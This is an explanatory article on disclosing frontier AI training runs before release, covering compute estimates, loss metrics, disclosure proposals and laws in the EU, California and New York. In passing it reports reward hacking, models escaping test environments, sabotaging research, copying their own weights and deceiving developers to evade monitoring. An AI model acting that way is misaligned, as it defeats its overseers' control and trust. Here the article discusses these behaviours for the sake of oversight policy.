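# Real-time public disclosure of frontier AI training runs

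## Training runs and what could be disclosed while they are under way

Live disclosure of AI training runs means publishing information about a new AI model while its developer is still making it, or within days of the event being disclosed. A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces a model or substantially improves one. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models in existence. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google conduct these runs in private. The public usually learns about a model on the day of its release, from a launch announcement and a long technical document called a system card. Advocates of live disclosure want developers to publish some of that information weeks or months sooner. How much a developer could disclose at any point depends on how far the model's development has progressed.

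### From plan to release

Before a training run starts, the company decides how large the model will be, how much data it will process, and how many chips it will need and for how long. Staff run small experiments to forecast how the full-size model will turn out, and they collect and clean the data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes filters that remove duplicates and harmful material. By this stage the company knows its budget, start date, data and forecast. Outsiders may see a data centre being built but cannot tell which model will be trained there.

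Pretraining comes next. A model is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength called its weight. The training software feeds the network text, has it assign probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During the run, engineers track the falling prediction error against their forecast, while outsiders generally do not know that the run has started. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not yet reliably follow instructions.

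During a training run, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's weights at one moment. They protect the run against hardware failure. They also matter for disclosure because each checkpoint is a working model that can be tested, used or stolen long before the run ends.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Staff train it further on worked examples, then apply reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining supplies the model's knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. At this stage the company learns things that nobody could infer from monitoring its hardware, such as which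 skills improved and where the model found a way to collect the reward without doing the task.

Evaluation, the testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, happens repeatedly during development. Developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results meet their specification, according to Bengio and colleagues. A model therefore has a long series of results, one set for each checkpoint tested, and the company eventually publishes a selection of them.

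A company's staff often start using a model in their work before its release. For example, Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that during prerelease testing the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this practice, which is called internal deployment, found that governance of it appeared to be absent. Only the company knows which of its staff use an unreleased model, for what, and with which permissions.

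### Four kinds of information

Proposals for live disclosure concern compute, training progress, evaluation results and incidents.

Compute is the amount of calculation that a run uses. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one elementary piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

C = N × H × U × t

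N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, U is the utilisation (the fraction of peak speed the run achieves) and t is the time in seconds. Utilisation stays well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on clusters of Nvidia H100 chips.

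Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

C = 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Each day adds about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 3. European law presumes that a model above that figure has "high-impact capabilities" (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The run passes 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law on frontier developers, on about day 29, with two months still to go. At 38% utilisation it would cross this second threshold on day 31, and at 43% on day 27. Before the run begins, a company that knows its chips and its schedule can therefore predict each crossing to within a few days, so giving advance notice is technically easy.

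For many models, the total, C, can also be estimated as 6 × weights × tokens, because training takes about six operations per weight per token. If the run above trained a model with a trillion weights, all of them active on every token, it processed about 52 trillion tokens. The total alone reveals little about the design, but if the number of weights is also published, any reader can work out the amount of data.

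A company could also publish its compute allocation, meaning how it divides its chips among research, safety work, serving customers and other purposes. The natural unit is the chip-hour, and the 90-day run uses 216 million of them.

The standard measure of training progress is log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss: the model's average error in predicting the next token, preferably on text that it never saw in training. For a text of T tokens,

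log-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed from t = 1 to T

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, writes the same quantity with base-2 logarithms, which gives the average number of bits per token that someone with the model would need to store the text without loss. For the three-token passage that is 1.11 bits.

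OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to adopt this measure in common, and argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it could be used to compare companies and inform shared safety standards. It is attractive for live disclosure because it is a single number that engineers can compute at any checkpoint without designing a new test. But comparisons between companies can mislead. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models cut text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the score per token. In the example, the three probabilities multiply to 0.1. If another company's software cuts the same passage into four tokens, and its model also gives the whole passage a probability of 0.1, the score drops from 0.77 to 0.58 although the prediction is no better.

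Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove that distortion, but the companies would still need a common test text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published scores come from a fixed dataset drawn from the company's codebase.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the more basic objection that log-perplexity covers only pretraining. On OpenAI's chart it hardly changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress between them came from post-training. Someone who followed only a live log-perplexity curve would have missed most of that progress.

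Evaluation results partly fill that gap. They include scores on capability tests, such as whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, and findings about behaviour, such as whether it misleads its testers. They are harder to interpret than compute or log-perplexity because a score depends on which checkpoint the testers used and how hard they tried to draw out the ability.

Incidents are events in development or use in which a model or its safeguards cause harm or a serious risk of it, such as a model breaking out of its test environment during training. A company cannot schedule incidents as it can compute reports, and in the first hours after one it may not understand what happened.

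### Who is told, how soon and in what detail

For each kind of information, a disclosure scheme has to fix the recipient, the latency and the level of detail.

Developers may disclose information to the public or to a trusted recipient, meaning a government body or an evaluator that receives information the public does not. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what companies should reveal about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of models in internal use. They intend the list for both public system cards and the private periodic reports that new laws require.

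Live disclosure differs from the documents that companies already publish in its latency, the time between an event and its disclosure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports a broad set of evaluations that the company ran before deployment. Readers get these results only after the company has decided to release. The delay can be longer when internal use comes first. Anthropic opened an early version of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its own staff on 24 February 2026. According to *Overview*, the opening page of an independent wiki about the model's system card, Anthropic published the card on 7 April, 42 days later, without putting the model on general sale. A duty to publish that began only with general release would not have applied on either date.

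Disclosures could range from a statement that a run has passed 10^26 FLOP to a daily curve of log-perplexity with the settings that produced it. Much of the worry about detailed disclosure is that it could reveal algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. A thief with enough chips can use stolen weights to run the finished model at once. Using stolen methods still requires gathering data and chips and training a model, but the thief can use them again on every later model.

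A progress report contains no weights, but its figures can give hints about methods. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's log-perplexity plotted against training compute instead of release dates. Such a chart would help the public tell whether gains come from better methods or more compute, and for the same reason it would help a rival measure how good OpenAI's methods are. Pachocki concedes that even the version with dates gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

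### Why the period before release matters

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a powerful model can harm people who have never used it while it is still inside the company. Criminals or hostile states may steal the weights, or steal the algorithmic secrets and build models of their own. Employees may misuse a model that nobody outside knows about. A model working as an autonomous agent may pursue goals that its makers did not intend, and could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers, possibly during training. Safety rules for cars, toys and medicines concentrate on testing before sale because the main danger is to the user, but METR argued that this approach fits advanced AI badly, since tests just before release come too late to prevent these earlier harms. A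 company can end internal use by switching the model off, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

METR based this argument on what models might do, and the record of Claude Mythos Preview has since given it some support. Before deploying the model internally, Anthropic carried out an alignment assessment, a check for unintended goals and harmful behaviour. *Section 4a* of the same wiki describes a 24-hour window in which a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel before staff could use the model in tools that let it act on its own. The team found no coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviours appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. This is one company's account of one model, but in this case Anthropic learned the important facts in the weeks between internal deployment and publication, when outsiders had no view of the model.

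Bengio and colleagues identify the lack of public information about development as the main evidence gap in their account of how companies build these systems. They consider it especially serious for models used internally, some of which are more capable than anything the companies sell. Developers know which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets. Independent researchers cannot fill the gap by repeating the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The survey covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates OpenAI's log-perplexity figures.

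METR wanted earlier testing, tighter security, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and published policies on how a company decides to scale up and how it will disclose dangerous capabilities. It did not ask companies to publish everything at once, and its concerns do not imply that they should. METR accepts that transparency sometimes weakens security, and that keeping a model's existence secret protects it slightly. It compares the problem to newly found software flaws, which responsible researchers do not announce immediately. A regulator with confidential reports could in principle police theft, misuse and misbehaving agents without any public disclosure.

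METR's other argument is that people have a right to understand what is going on, so that they can give input or prepare. This argument does require public disclosure. METR's example is a model that makes photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who know such a model exists can be suspicious of photographs, but a confidential report to a regulator would leave the public unaware of it and easy to fool.

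## Proposals for disclosure before and during training

Most proposals for disclosure before release would inform both regulators and the public, giving a government the sensitive details and everyone else a summary. The proposals range from a notice that a training run is about to start to a public record of nearly everything that AI researchers do. They show what people have thought of and which objections they foresaw, but no developer or government has put any of them into practice in full, so they provide no evidence that live disclosure works. Each proposal does make assumptions about who would act on the information and how, and those assumptions can be criticized before anyone tries it.

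### Registries and advance notice

The first proposals were for little more than a list of models. In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for national registries of large AI models, so that governments would know which models companies were building. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A registry helps officials who already have some power over developers decide whom to question or inspect, but it gives the public nothing to act on if the entries stay confidential.

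Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what a fuller notice could contain. His starting point was a promise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training and to be open with the public about how they did so. Where publication would be too risky or would reveal too many commercial secrets, they would give the details to trusted recipients such as their home governments. The promise did not specify which details. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested eight items that a company could share before a run begins:

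1. the dates on which it expects training to start and end;
2. the compute it expects to use, in FLOP;
3. a description of the pretraining data, including whether they contain biological sequences and what the company has done to stop anyone planting harmful material in them;
4. the capability level it expects, and whether that comes close to any of its risk thresholds;
5. how it will monitor progress, capabilities and risks during the run;
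6. the location, owner, main energy source and total computing power of each cluster of chips;
7. its physical, personnel and cyber security measures;
8. who will evaluate the model, inside and outside the company, with what resources and for how many weeks.

Belfield intends different items for different readers. Government evaluators who know the end date can keep staff free for it, cyber agencies can help to guard the cluster, and schools and job centres can prepare for the model's arrival. The eighth item works through reputation. If a company promised an outside tester eight weeks and its system card later described a three-day test, it would face questions about the difference.

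Belfield's most useful idea is that the items constrain one another. More chips running for longer provide more compute, and the amount of compute limits how large a model a company can train and how much data it can use. Scaling laws, formulas that researchers have fitted to earlier runs, then roughly predict how capable the model will be. Outsiders can have more confidence in each of the dates, compute, data and predicted capability if they all fit together, and know what to ask about if they don't.

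Take again the run on 100,000 chips for 90 days, which uses about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Suppose that its developer declared only 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who knew the dates and the size of the cluster could work out the utilisation that this implies:

U = 10^26 / (100,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000) ≈ 0.13

That is about a third of the 38 to 43% cited for Llama 3.1. Either the chips spent most of their time on something else or the declared figure is too low. The data allow a second check. If the developer declared the full 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP but a dataset of only 5 trillion tokens, read once, the model would need about 10 trillion weights:

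3.1 × 10^26 / (6 × 5 × 10^12) ≈ 10^13

This comes to half a token per weight, whereas a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. Developers depart from that rule for good reasons, and they sometimes repeat data, so a mismatch alone proves nothing.

The bigger weakness is that all the figures come from the same company, which can falsify them consistently. Outsiders could test the cluster figures most easily, since satellite images show features such as gas turbines and connections to power plants. The predicted capability is the hardest figure to determine precisely, because scaling laws for pretraining do not cover the gains from post-training.

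Belfield accepts that dates, compute and cluster details would help competitors estimate a company's costs and release plans. He leaves open how much should be public for most items, but on security he says governments should get the full account and the public should learn only whether the measures are sufficient. He sees little commercial risk in naming the evaluators, because companies already do so in their system cards. Disclosure should also take little extra work, since a company has all this information before it starts an expensive run.

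Every item on the list is a plan, a forecast or a description of the starting point, so people would learn how a company intended to monitor its run but not what the monitoring found.

### Announcing a new capability

An earlier proposal, in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), does cover findings. The essay is by Dean W. Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, and were looking for measures both could support. One was to tell the public when a laboratory first observes a major new capability, as measured by the laboratory's own safety plan. The laboratory would have to disclose only that it had reached the capability, not how. The federal government's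 AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the laboratory.

Ball and Kokotajlo expect voters and outside experts to act on this information. They argue that a democracy cannot deliberate about AI if hardly anyone knows what companies are building, and that it might pass clueless laws or fail to pass ones it needs. They also fear that only the companies and a few senior officials might know that a world-changing system exists. An anonymous notice would do much to address these concerns. In METR's example of a model that makes photorealistic pictures, people need to know that such a model exists much more than they need to know who made it.

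Anonymity, however, would keep anyone from questioning the company about its safeguards, and rivals would probably guess its name anyway because there are so few frontier laboratories. The laboratory also controls what leads to an announcement, and has nothing to announce if it sets its thresholds high or tests late. Ball and Kokotajlo's other proposals would help a little. They include legal protection for whistleblowers, so that an employee could report a dangerous result that managers had kept quiet. Companies would also publish the goals they train models to follow and their safety cases, which are arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact the safety cases and would not need a regulator to approve them.

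Even with a trigger this loose, the rule could get information to the public sooner. If Anthropic had already seen by the start of internal use that Claude Mythos Preview showed a large jump in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, the public would have learned of it six weeks before the system card appeared.

### Reporting on the models that build models

Charnock and colleagues would replace the single announcement with a regular report on models that do "privileged tasks" inside a company. These tasks include AI research, writing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the training infrastructure. A model that is also on sale counts if staff use it for this work. These models matter for training runs because a flawed or compromised one could damage its successors while they are still in training.

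Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for developers to answer every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. Developers would report how internal models score on public tests of AI research ability, what share of the compute for running models inside the company goes to them (averaged over the past month), how long they usually work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and whether the company has tried to get a model to fool its monitors. Charnock and colleagues leave the exact meaning of "significantly" to later work, but they mention that a company could be required to report whenever something invalidated its previous argument that internal use was safe. The public would get a summary, with redactions where necessary, and regulators or independent evaluators would get the details.

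For companies that find the whole list too much, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions to answer first:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what would it do about them?
- How far do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- Which safeguards are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review?

This short list omits the share of compute, although Charnock and colleagues regard shifts in it as a sign of how fast a company is automating its research. They worry that publishing a jump in this share could push rivals to automate faster. Where even a summary would reveal too much, they would send the figures only to regulators, or to outsiders who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

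Charnock and colleagues expect these reports to help outside experts find weaknesses that a company's own staff had missed, let policymakers base rules on actual practice, and lead companies to compete to look the most careful. But they acknowledge that a company could also point to a rival with weaker controls to justify its own, and that managers might avoid examining their practices closely if they had to publish what they found.

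They also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to catch a false report without access to the models, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. This seems optimistic for companies in a close race, which would benefit immediately from hiding a problem and might never be penalized.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants legal duties instead. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, the group and allied organisations argued that voluntary transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). In October, the group proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).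 The group's August blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), contains a detailed scheme for such disclosure.

The blueprint would apply to a company that has trained, or has started to train, a model using at least 10^26 FLOP, and that has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company could therefore have to report before it finished its first such model. It would file every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI had automated its research. The group borrowed this structure from American securities law, under which listed companies publish quarterly accounts and announce major events within days.

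The filings would rely on quantities that an auditor can check. A company would report the share of compute that goes to autonomous AI work in each area of research, and the share of that work's output that a human has examined. It would also have to show that this review is meaningful, for example that reviewers get no more output than they can properly assess and can step in before the company uses it. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time the AI replaced, would only supplement these figures.

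Federal officials would act on the filings. Americans for Responsible Innovation reasons that fixed safety standards work only if AI advances slowly enough for the periodic reviews to keep up, and automated research could make it advance too fast. Officials who saw automation accelerating could examine the company or tighten the next set of standards. In an emergency they could halt development at once, though the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The law would punish companies for knowingly false statements and missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This removes one reason to conceal bad news, although an examination prompted by a disclosure could still uncover violations.

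The public would see far less than officials, because the filings would be confidential and companies would publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. The government would also publish an annual report combining information from all the companies. The public might therefore learn of a sudden jump in automation many months after officials did, and be unable to tell which company it happened at.

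### Total research transparency

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project proposed much more disclosure than the notice he had suggested two years earlier. Its Plan A is an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead. Under the deal, the public would see nearly all AI research as it happened, which the group calls total research transparency. According to *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), the principle is roughly that everyone can see what any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that a researcher can run.

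The scheme separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres would run approved models for customers. All training and experiments would take place in research data centres, which tech companies would continue to own and operate. American and Chinese monitors would make sure that each company logged its activities there. The information would go into three databases:

- An opaque internal database would hold the model weights, the numbers that a model computes while it runs, some of the training data and some of the training settings. No human could view it directly, including the company's own researchers.
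- A transparent internal database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Only people physically inside the secure site would have direct access.
- A transparent public database would record everything that went into or out of the site, and anyone could read it.

Anything in the transparent internal database would become public as soon as somebody asked for it. For instance, a member of the public could have an AI search the internal records and write a report on a particular line of research, which everyone else could then read. Anyone could also buy compute on the site, watch a model's loss curve with almost no delay while it trained, and run experiments on its checkpoints.

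Checkpoints are the most sensitive part. The AI Futures Project would keep them on site and, as an extra layer of defence, limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, with the capacity allocated by auction. At that rate, sending a trillion weights at two bytes each (two million megabytes) would take about 23 days. The limit would not stop a theft by itself, but the thief would have to win all the capacity at auction for that whole time, and a copy of everything sent would appear in the public database, so somebody would have time to notice.

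The group compared this scheme with three alternatives. The first, filtered transparency, would put researchers and their chips inside a secure boundary with American and Chinese auditors, and the public would get redacted reports that both sides had approved. But the researchers could come and go, so they would carry many of the algorithms out in their heads. The second, algorithmic security, would prevent this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communication with the outside world, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditors' judgement with little means of checking it. The third is to ban AI research that needs large amounts of compute, which governments could enforce through declarations and physical inspections without seeing any algorithms. The group treats this ban as part of a separate plan because it would be incompatible with Plan A, which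 allows new models.

Publishing algorithms would help covert projects that evade the treaty, but keeping them secret would leave regulators and the public less able to judge what companies are doing. The AI Futures Project considers bad regulation the greater danger. It also doubts that anyone could keep algorithms secret from the most capable governments. It therefore accepts that most algorithms would leak under its scheme, and would limit the harm mainly by restricting the development of new ones.

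Its main argument for openness is that regulators and companies would make better decisions. Under present secrecy, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate, which gives them an obvious conflict of interest. If the evidence were public, academics, rival companies and courts could look for mistakes in a company's safety case, and many more researchers could study how to align the newest models.

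The group's second argument is that openness would make it harder to concentrate power. If a company or government secretly trained a model to be loyal to it, the logs would contain evidence of this. Other companies and countries could catch up with the leader, so no single one would control the best AI. Openness would also make the treaty easier to enforce, because a cheat might outwit a small group of overworked auditors but could not predict how the whole world would analyse the records.

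Total transparency would also change what companies want to research. Many researchers think it helps safety that today's models reason in text people can read. But each company has a reason to explore "neuralese", reasoning in numbers instead of words, in case a rival does it first and gains an advantage. If every method became public immediately, that advantage would vanish and everyone would see the attempt. This argument depends heavily on the treaty, because a company that published its methods alone would lose its lead while its rivals kept the same incentives. Even if all companies published, they might advance faster by building on each other's discoveries unless some rule limited the pace.

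Besides the leaks, the AI Futures Project names two drawbacks. Leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the scheme, and companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour, because they could no longer hide the results. Losing that research would weaken the group's main argument, since the quality of public debate about safety depends on the studies that people run. Outsiders would make up for some of the missing work if they could test the checkpoints themselves.

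Cotra's support for the idea comes from her work at METR, where she had just spent months on a public report about the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. Her team had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When more people joined the discussion, new considerations came up. Under total transparency, scientists could look at everything first and work out later what was relevant. Enforcement would also be simpler, because researchers at competing companies could see when someone violated the spirit of even a vague rule and object immediately.

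Cotra nonetheless calls the scheme "a very tall order", because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to sacrifice much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system of outside audits is more likely, and she is keen to expand METR's work with embedded evaluators. Her judgement that audits would be second best deserves some weight, since auditing is her job.

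### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Content | Recipient | Latency | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National registries | Which large models exist | Government | On registration | National law |
| Belfield | Eight items about a planned run | Public, with sensitive details for governments | Before the run starts | Voluntary; outsiders compare plans with results |
| Ball and Kokotajlo in TIME | The fact that a laboratory has reached a major new capability | Public, possibly without the laboratory's name | When the laboratory first observes it | Law or voluntary commitment; whistleblowers |
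| Charnock and colleagues | Capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of internal models | Public summary; details for regulators and evaluators | 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | None of its own; could feed into reports that laws already require |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Automation of AI research and human review of it | Federal government; limited public summaries | Quarterly; four business days for a material change | Examinations; penalties for false statements and missing records |
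| AI Futures Project | Nearly all research, excluding model weights | Everyone | Almost none | American and Chinese monitors; public scrutiny |

Only total research transparency combines prompt public disclosure with strong enforcement, and it would need a treaty between two rival powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes prompt, legally binding disclosure, but achieves this by keeping most of the information from the public. Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal makes disclosure both prompt and public by limiting it to a single fact. Verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) is another attempt to make a small amount of public information trustworthy. A company would regularly publish figures on how it divides its compute, and an auditor would check them.

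Except for total research transparency, the schemes that require prompt disclosure of an event all rely on the company to recognise that the event has happened. The company must decide whether a capability is major, or whether a change is significant or material, and outsiders could not easily tell a company that had nothing to report from one that had kept quiet. This is a good reason to combine such triggers with a fixed schedule, as both Charnock and colleagues and Americans for Responsible Innovation do. Regulators will notice if a quarterly report is missing, and a company that has to answer the same questions every three months must either disclose the change or lie about it in writing.

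## What laws require developers to report before release

California and the European Union require developers to report some facts about unreleased models, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. Nearly all of these reports go to government offices, which keep them confidential. The public can read a company's general safety policy at any time but has no right to information about a particular model until outsiders can use it.

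### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first American duty to report a training run in progress. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company had to tell the Commerce Department, on an ongoing basis, what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm.

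The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total power. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example has exactly that capacity, so both rules would have applied to its 90-day run.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and having them cover activities planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the executive order requiring the reports in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. The reports were for officials only, and the proposed rule would not have made them public.

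### The European Union

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. A company planning the example run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations would know before training starts that the run will pass the Act's threshold of 10^25, so the two weeks would begin before training. Counting from when the run actually passes the threshold, on day 3, would instead put the deadline on day 17.

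This is the closest any current law comes to requiring advance notice of a particular training run. The notice goes to the Commission, which must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline for adding a model to the list. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the European market, so it is unclear how far the duty to notify covers a model that only a company's own staff use.

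The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to run lighter tests at set points in a model's development, such as after a certain amount of compute, and to give the Commission's AI Office a full report by the time the model goes on the market. They also agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office by deadlines that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, is five days. Signatories agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

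Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not impose them until August 2026, a year after the duties began.

### California

California's SB 53 has the most developed rules in the United States, and its duties apply from 1 January 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law covers any company that has started training a model and intends to use at least 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

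A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. When it deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use. Employees are not third parties, and the definition excludes access given mainly for evaluation. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing anything about it.

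For that period, the law requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries under the state's public records law. The summaries can also come later than public disclosure. A company that began internal use just after a quarterly filing could publish a system card 42 days later, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, and still have weeks left before its next summary was due.

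An earlier version of the bill required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of models they used internally, which would have been a form of public disclosure before release. Late amendments replaced this with confidential summaries, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025).

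They also narrowed the definition of an incident. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The deadlines are reasonably short, but few events qualify. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a hostile state quietly copied an unreleased model, which is one of the main dangers METR described, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition until someone was hurt. A signatory to the EU code would have to report it within five days.

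Only one category does not require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke out of a test and into another company's computers might meet none of these conditions.

SB 53 also leaves a gap at the start of a run. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training with the intention of reaching 10^26 operations, but the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that. Under a literal reading, an incident on day 20 of the example run would not involve a frontier model, because the run doesn't cross the threshold until about day 29. A court might read the law more broadly.

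Starting in January 2027, the public will get an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. An incident that the office reviews just after one report could stay out of public view for a year, and the next report would not name the company. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

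### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that it would create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). These brought the law close to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

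The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same definition of an incident and the same confidential summaries on internal use. But it requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days.

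New York also has a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. This requires much less than the registries of models that Hadfield and others proposed in 2023. The statement gives the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but nothing about training runs. It must be renewed every two years, or sooner if something material changes. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

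A clause lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including information after a critical incident. This clause is more promising for live disclosure because New York could use it to introduce some public disclosure before release without passing another law.

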